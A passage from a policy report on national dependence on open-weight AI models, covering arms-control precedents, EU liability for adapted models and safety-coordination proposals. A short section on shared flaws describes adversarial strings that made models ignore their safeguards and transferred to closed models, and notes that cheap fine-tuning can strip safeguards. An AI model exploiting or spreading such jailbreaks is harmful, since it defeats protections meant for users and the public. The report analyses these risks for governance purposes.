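The system also needs memory for each user's conversation, and servers normally come with eight chips, so a ministry would want at least two servers for Kimi K3. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $600,000. A whole civil service would need several pairs of servers to answer everyone promptly. That would still be a small import, because one copy of Kimi K3 runs on 16 chips, and the export rule that the United States dropped in 2025 would have let a country like Slovenia buy about 50,000 advanced chips.

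Changing a model of this size is much harder than running it. Full training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight in a common set-up, because the computer also stores a correction for each weight and running averages of earlier corrections. Kimi K3 would need 45 terabytes, the memory of some 320 H200 chips, which is ten times as many chips as AI Singapore used for its latest model. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need less memory, but they are better suited to changing a model's tone than to teaching it a new language. A country may therefore have full control over how it uses the largest open models but little practical ability to change them.

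Small models are catching up quickly enough to make this less of a problem. Willison reports that Qwen3.8, with 27 billion weights, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's main index, one point below GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best AI by a year or less. A hospital with one server can benefit from that progress only if it keeps moving to newer models.

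### Whether rival suppliers are enough

Roman Kyslyi answered worries about renewal by saying that models are a commodity, and the December 2026 scores support that view well. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, Hy4 326 and Ergo 323, so a government that lost one of these publishers could switch to another with a modest loss. If Beijing stopped all Chinese companies from publishing, the best open model would be Ergo, about three months of progress behind Kimi.

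That insurance against a ban on Chinese models is recent. In August 2026 the American model Inkling trailed China's Kimi K3 by about nine points on Epoch's index, or roughly seven months of progress at the usual rate. A ban would have hurt governments much more in August than in December.

Competition also gives companies a reason to publish their models. A company that trails the leaders can win users by giving its model away, as Amazon and Meta are now doing, and when one publisher closes its models, another has more to gain by opening its own. Over the past two years, new publishers have more than made up for those that pulled back, but two years is a short record compared with the decades an air force depends on its supplier.

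Several companies might also stop publishing models in the same year for the same reason, and a second supplier would then be no protection. Meta withheld Muse Spark, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, because of what the models could help attackers do, and all strong models will raise that concern as they improve. Alderson adds that rising training costs could leave only a handful of companies able to make such models.

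A government that then had to do without both American and Chinese models would have few alternatives. France's Mistral is the strongest supplier outside the two countries, and its Medium 3.5 model scored 143 in April 2026, 19 points below the best model at the time. Fully domestic models are mostly weaker still, although India's Sarvam and Switzerland's Apertus publish weights that others can adapt. Governments could also keep using the last good American or Chinese release, which would start out ahead of Mistral's model. Mistral or a national team would need more than a year to overtake it, assuming they could sustain the recent rate of progress without the leading companies' models to learn from.

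## Safety coordination: what the arms record and current proposals show

When publishers hold back a model for fear of misuse, as Meta did with Muse Spark, they protect the governments that build on open weights but also deprive them of a newer base model. An international agreement to restrict dangerous AI would repeatedly put these governments in the same position. Their dependence could make such an agreement easier to reach, because only a few suppliers would have to sign, but harder to sustain if dependent states suspected that safety was an excuse for control. Arms suppliers have long used their position to limit other countries' weapons, with mixed results.

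### South Korea's missile limits

In the 1970s South Korea's state weapons laboratory developed a ballistic missile with help from American and French contractors. In 1978 the missile carried a 500-kilogram payload 180 kilometres, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. Washington also suspected the laboratory of secretly starting a nuclear weapons programme. In 1979 the United States agreed to let South Korea buy American missile technology, and in return South Korea agreed to build no ballistic missile with a range above 180 kilometres or a payload above 500 kilograms. These limits matched the 1978 result, so the agreement kept the programme at the level it had already reached. The agreement needed both limits because a missile that carries a heavy warhead a short distance can carry a light one further.

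The limits lasted 42 years, but the two governments kept loosening them.

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | South Korea wanted American technology |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | Entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg at full range | North Korean attacks in 2010 |
| 2017 | 800 km | None | North Korean nuclear and missile tests |
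| 2021 | None | None | Summit between Presidents Moon and Biden |

The 2001 change took five years of talks (Wagner, *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*, 2001). South Korea asked for the next change after North Korea sank one of its warships and shelled an island. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), a range of 800 kilometres let South Korea strike all of North Korea from the southern city of Daegu. Open Nuclear Network's *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines* dates the end of the payload limit to 2017. In 2020 Washington also agreed to let South Korea develop solid-fuel space rockets. The Nation Thailand's *S. Korea, US agree to end missile guidelines* reported that President Moon's aides called the end of the last limits in May 2021 "missile sovereignty".

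South Korea kept the bargain, as far as is publicly known. It also did not acquire nuclear weapons, though American troops and the American promise to defend it probably contributed more to that than the missile limits did. Domestic politics helped too. Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* reports that the government disbanded the laboratory's missile team after President Park Chung-hee's death in 1979. It also criticizes the limits as much stricter than those on other American allies.

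The limits did little to slow the wider arms race, because North Korea was not a party to them. From 2001 they also allowed South Korea to build cruise missiles of any range if the payload stayed under 500 kilograms, and it built some that reportedly fly more than 1,000 kilometres. Three years after the limits ended, it paraded a ballistic missile with a reported eight-tonne warhead.

Washington was in an unusually strong position in this bargain. It supplied the technology, defended the buyer, and could measure the range of a test flight with its radars. A publisher of open weights has none of these advantages over the governments that download its models.

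### Supplier clubs and rival sellers

One supplier's conditions have little effect if the buyer can go to another, so suppliers have tried to agree on common rules. In 1987 the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its members undertake to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and of the technology for them. The regime is voluntary and has no inspectors. It mainly restricts what members sell and leaves them largely free to build their own missiles. Membership can be a reward for restraint. Wagner reported that the United States announced its support for South Korea's entry on the day South Korea announced its new 300-kilometre limit.

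India's experience is a fair indication of what a supplier club can do. In 1993, after American sanctions, Russia agreed not to transfer the technology for an advanced rocket engine that India wanted for launching satellites, and sold it a few finished engines instead. India then developed its own, which first flew successfully in 2014, so the suppliers had delayed it by about twenty years. They had less success where a seller stayed outside the club, as when North Korea sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and others throughout the 1990s.

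The Office of Technology Assessment described the conventional arms trade of 1991 as a buyers' market. Factories could make far more weapons than governments wanted, and sellers increasingly won orders by including the technology to produce the weapons locally. Each new producer added to the surplus and needed exports of its own. Iraq had little arms industry but had bought a vast arsenal from the Soviet Union, Western Europe, China and several developing countries.

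The economist Kenneth Flamm, a former Pentagon official, traced part of the problem to cheap American licences. *An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation* (Flamm, 1998) gives the example of a company that licenses technology to Japan for $800 million after taxpayers have spent $4 billion developing it. The deal looks profitable to the company if it expects to lose less than $800 million in later sales to Japanese competitors, but the company ignores what the licence costs other American companies and the government. Allies could then put American radar designs into their own fighters and offer those for export. Washington cited the allies' fighters as a reason both to develop a better one and to sell its own to the same customers.

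American arms sellers faced less foreign competition than the argument "if we don't sell it, someone else will" implied. Flamm quotes a Pentagon forecast of arms deliveries for 1994 to 2000 in which American and foreign companies would compete for only 11 percent. For another 48 percent, the United States was the only source of the weapon the customer was likely to want. The argument is stronger for open models today, because a government that cannot get one can download another of similar quality the same day. A company that posts weights makes the same kind of calculation as Flamm's licensor, because it gains users while other people bear most of the harm if criminals misuse the model.

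Flamm's remedy was an "inner circle" of close allies that would get access to the American arms market and selected American technology in exchange for accepting limits on their exports to everyone else. His precedent was MEADS, an air-defence system that the United States, Germany, France and Italy agreed in 1995 to develop together, on condition that all four approved any export. France left the following year to save money. No country ever put the complete system into service, so the export condition was hardly tested.

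### What an agreement could still reach

A supplier club for open models would have to act before release, because nobody can enforce conditions on weights that people have already downloaded. After release, governments can still put pressure on chip supply, companies that host models, and publishers' decisions about later versions. But rules on chips and hosting don't affect anyone who runs a model privately on machines they already own, so only a decision not to publish keeps a new model from everyone.

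The best argument that dependence helps safety coordination is that few countries control the supply of models. Companies in the United States and China publish nearly all the strongest open models, so a limit agreed by both governments would cover most of the world's supply without needing the consent of countries such as Slovenia or Chile. Mistral would be the main company outside it.

The same limit would take control over renewal away from every state that adapts foreign models. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, predicts that governments and companies may stop publishing models above some level of capability. That has not happened yet, but the pressure will grow as models improve. A government that expects such a limit has a reason to start training its own models now, and a later agreement would then have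 one more party to include.

### Who answers for an adapted model

The Greek researchers fine-tuned a model that Meta had pretrained, and a hospital might use a third party's version of it. The European Union's AI Act is meant to assign responsibility along such a chain. It places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company or public body that develops the model and puts it on the European market. Providers must, among other things, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents.

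In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If so, the new provider's duties generally cover only what it changed. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model in the most powerful class and a third of 10²³ for any other.

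The table applies the test to projects from earlier sections, estimating computing at six calculations per weight per token. It treats the computing used to train the base models in rows two, four and five as unknown. Rows three and four are invented examples.

| Adaptation | Calculations used | A third of the original, or the substitute | Share of that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece's Krikri, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2% |
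| Slovenia's GaMS, 12 billion weights | 1.0 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² | 30% |
| Krikri's text on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights | 5.0 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| Krikri's text on a 70-billion-weight model of unknown training | 5.0 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² | 150% |
| Nous Research's removal of Qwen's political slant | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.03% |

No team in the table that adapted a real model would become a provider. The Greek team would have had to do 42 times as much training to become one. The third and fourth rows describe identical work, and the team in the fourth row is responsible only because the publisher did not disclose how much computing it used. The team could probably estimate that figure and avoid the lower limit, but the rule gives teams a small reason to prefer publishers that disclose how they trained a model.

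The last row shows a more serious problem. Nous changed how Qwen discusses Chinese politics with a tiny fraction of the computing specified in the test, and a careless team can weaken a model's safeguards with just as little. The Commission presumably chose computing because it is easy to measure, but it is a poor proxy for how much a modification changes a model's behaviour.

The original publisher is therefore responsible for the version it released, and often nobody is responsible for the adapted model itself. Responsibility moves to whoever builds a product on it. The Act sets separate duties for companies that sell high-risk systems, which include some medical software, so a firm such as Slovenia's Better might have to show that its hospital application is safe. A foreign publisher of a free and open model below the most powerful class does not need a representative in the EU. The Act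 also exempts systems used only for defence or national security, so an army that adapts a model answers only to its own government.

### One flaw in many countries' models

Governments have chosen Llama as a base for at least 14 national projects. Sharing a base doesn't change the expected number of flawed models, but it makes many models far more likely to be flawed at once. Suppose a base model has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw that survives adaptation. If 14 countries share one base, there is a 10 percent chance that all 14 models have the flaw. If each country trained its own model with an independent 10 percent risk, the expected number of flawed models would still be 1.4, but the chance that seven or more were flawed would be about 1 in 5,500.

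Real models would be less independent than this, because teams train on much of the same internet text and often on the same foreign models' outputs. Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made openly available models ignore their safeguards, and many of the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google. Training from scratch gives a country some protection from a shared flaw, but less than the arithmetic suggests.

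Repair is also slower than for ordinary software. A software company can send out a patch in days, but a publisher cannot correct weights that others hold. It can release a new version, but each national team then has to repeat weeks of training or find its own repair. An attacker needs only the published base model to start looking for the flaw, and can then try to exploit it in every national model built from that base.

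One good test of a shared base model helps every country that uses it. Government institutes that test AI have begun to work together on such tests, and in November 2024 institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first exercise, on the largest Llama 3.1 model, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Singapore and Japan then led tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers still had to check the grading done by language models. A later exercise tested AI agents.

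Gemma 2 was a good model to test because Slovenia, Singapore and Japan had all built on it. But the institutes tested the models as Google and Mistral had released them, so each adapted model still needs its own tests. The American and British institutes later tested Kimi K3 as released, too.

The network depends on its members' willingness to share what they find, and a country that cannot test a model itself has to rely on what other governments choose to tell it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that Washington had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not say what was in it. Allied governments were among those waiting to find out.

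### What the proposals ask of states that adapt

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. They worry that this development could go faster than people can check it.

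Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan in the autumn and added detail in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for American legislation that covers risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, speed limits that prevent AI from fully improving itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause and wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

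Britain's plan is wider and vaguer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

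| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would ask of a state that only adapts models | Likely effect on that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Companies that automate AI research | Political support at most | Slower change in base models |
| Amodei's plan | American frontier developers, with parallel talks with China | Nothing directly | Slower change, and possibly weaker Chinese open models |
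| Manchester Compact | Governments that sign it | Human oversight of its own systems, incident reports, independent checks | New duties for ministries, better warning of shared flaws |

None of these would stop Slovenia from training a model on Slovene, and the first two would hardly affect it. Slower progress would even strengthen a dependent state's position. In the invented example from the theory section, the annual value of company A's models rose by €15 million each year, so after two years a country that kept its old copy was losing €30 million a year. If progress were half as fast, it would be losing €15 million a year, and A's refusal to publish the next version would matter half as much.

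That advantage disappears if only some suppliers slow down. If American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, governments would have more reason to build on Chinese models, and American companies could reasonably complain that they had lost customers without making anyone safer. Arms sellers made the same argument in the 1990s. Amodei's answer is to hold talks with China while continuing to limit the chips it can buy. But those limits also affect the companies behind Qwen, GLM and Kimi, which supply many national projects.

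The politics of safety coordination are unpromising for now. In September, Trump and six American companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, although the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Amodei's ideas got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) thinks they could pass a bill, though Trump may resist it.

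Several middle powers have echoed Burnham's theme or raised it before he did. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote in September that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight" (AsiaOne, *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026)). Australia's Anthony Albanese has also backed tighter safeguards (Information Age, *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026)). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that these countries increasingly see a need to cooperate. An agreement among them would matter most for incident reporting, which they can do without anyone's permission. It could not slow the leading laboratories. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the United States and China on board for that.

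### Whether sovereign AI makes agreement harder

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) warns mainly against "strong" sovereignty, where a state wants every part of its AI to be domestic. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that such projects need so much money and secrecy that they end up close to the armed forces, which then get first claim on what they build. In his view, other states respond in kind and bring about the hostile competition they were trying to protect themselves from. He also expects open-source AI to suffer as governments make research secret.

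Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, reach a similar conclusion with a diagram of causes and effects. In their model, a state that measures itself against a rival builds more data centres and trains more specialists. The rival responds by building too, or by attacking what the first state has built, as Iran did when it sent drones against data centres. The model has no numbers yet and assumes that AI will become an instrument of national power, so it can explain how a race could start but not how likely one is.

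Most national projects differ greatly from those in these accounts. Latam-GPT and GaMS are adaptations of American models, and better translation into Slovene would not start an arms race. Clancy and Naugle's paper counts the frontier models a country has made itself, and the countries behind these two projects would score zero. The roughly twenty national projects that train from scratch are also far from the frontier. Frazier's prediction about open-source AI has not come true so far, since more American companies publish strong models now than in early 2025. The arms-race argument is stronger for the richest projects, in the Emirates or South Korea, and would become much stronger if any of them caught up.

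Supporters of sovereign AI reply that a state without its own expertise cannot judge what suppliers tell it. Luca Belli, a Brazil-based researcher, defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI, and thinks countries should build it through cooperation (Belli 2026, *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*). Britain's technology secretary has argued more bluntly that a country that wants leverage must be "an indispensable partner", according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

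Britain's history suggests that this expertise need not come from training a national model. According to *Against Comparative Advantage*, the Foundation Model Taskforce considered a "BritGPT" and decided it was a poor use of public money. The taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests other people's models. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The next day Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee and argued for international action (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute's work depends partly on American companies letting it test their models, which they could stop doing.

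Arms control offers an older precedent. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of experts to work out how seismometers could detect underground nuclear tests. Scientists from Sweden and Norway led much of its work for twenty years, and the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty grew out of it. Neither country had nuclear weapons, although Sweden had studied building them until the late 1960s, and some of its experts came from that work. These small states made it much harder to claim that a ban could not be checked, but they did not decide whether the superpowers would stop testing.

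Fear of dependence can also draw attention away from safety. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises a workshop held five days after Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026. Participants found that discussions of sovereignty rarely covered dangers that cross borders, such as AI-assisted biological attacks. The order was partly about a model's dangerous abilities, but most foreign reaction was about the American "kill switch". Access can look political even when it is restricted for safety. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites a report that the US treasury secretary used a visit to Japan to tell its government that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. A government denied a model cannot easily tell whether the reason was safety or bargaining.

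Several of these proposals involve a bargain like the one South Korea made in 1979, in which the supplier offers access and the buyer accepts limits.

| Bargain | What the supplier offers | What the buyer accepts | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1979 | Missile technology | Limits on range and payload | Radar tracking of test flights |
| Flamm's inner circle | The American arms market and selected technology | Limits on exports to outsiders | Export approvals |
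| Frazier's tiered agreements | Research facilities and data, then advanced capabilities and scarce chips | Transparency about its own AI | Technical monitoring and inspections |
| Assured access, discussed at Stanford | Guaranteed use of the best American models | Safety and security commitments | Not settled |

The Stanford workshop identified three obstacles to the last of these. Many governments do not believe that American promises would outlast a change of policy. Countries that lack something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, would have little to bargain with. And governments more worried about jobs than rogue AI may see no reason to make the commitments. South Korea had strong reasons to accept its limits, including American soldiers on its territory. A state that can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free would lose much less by refusing. Guaranteed access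 is worth most for the few tasks, such as finding flaws in critical software, where a model three months behind is not good enough.
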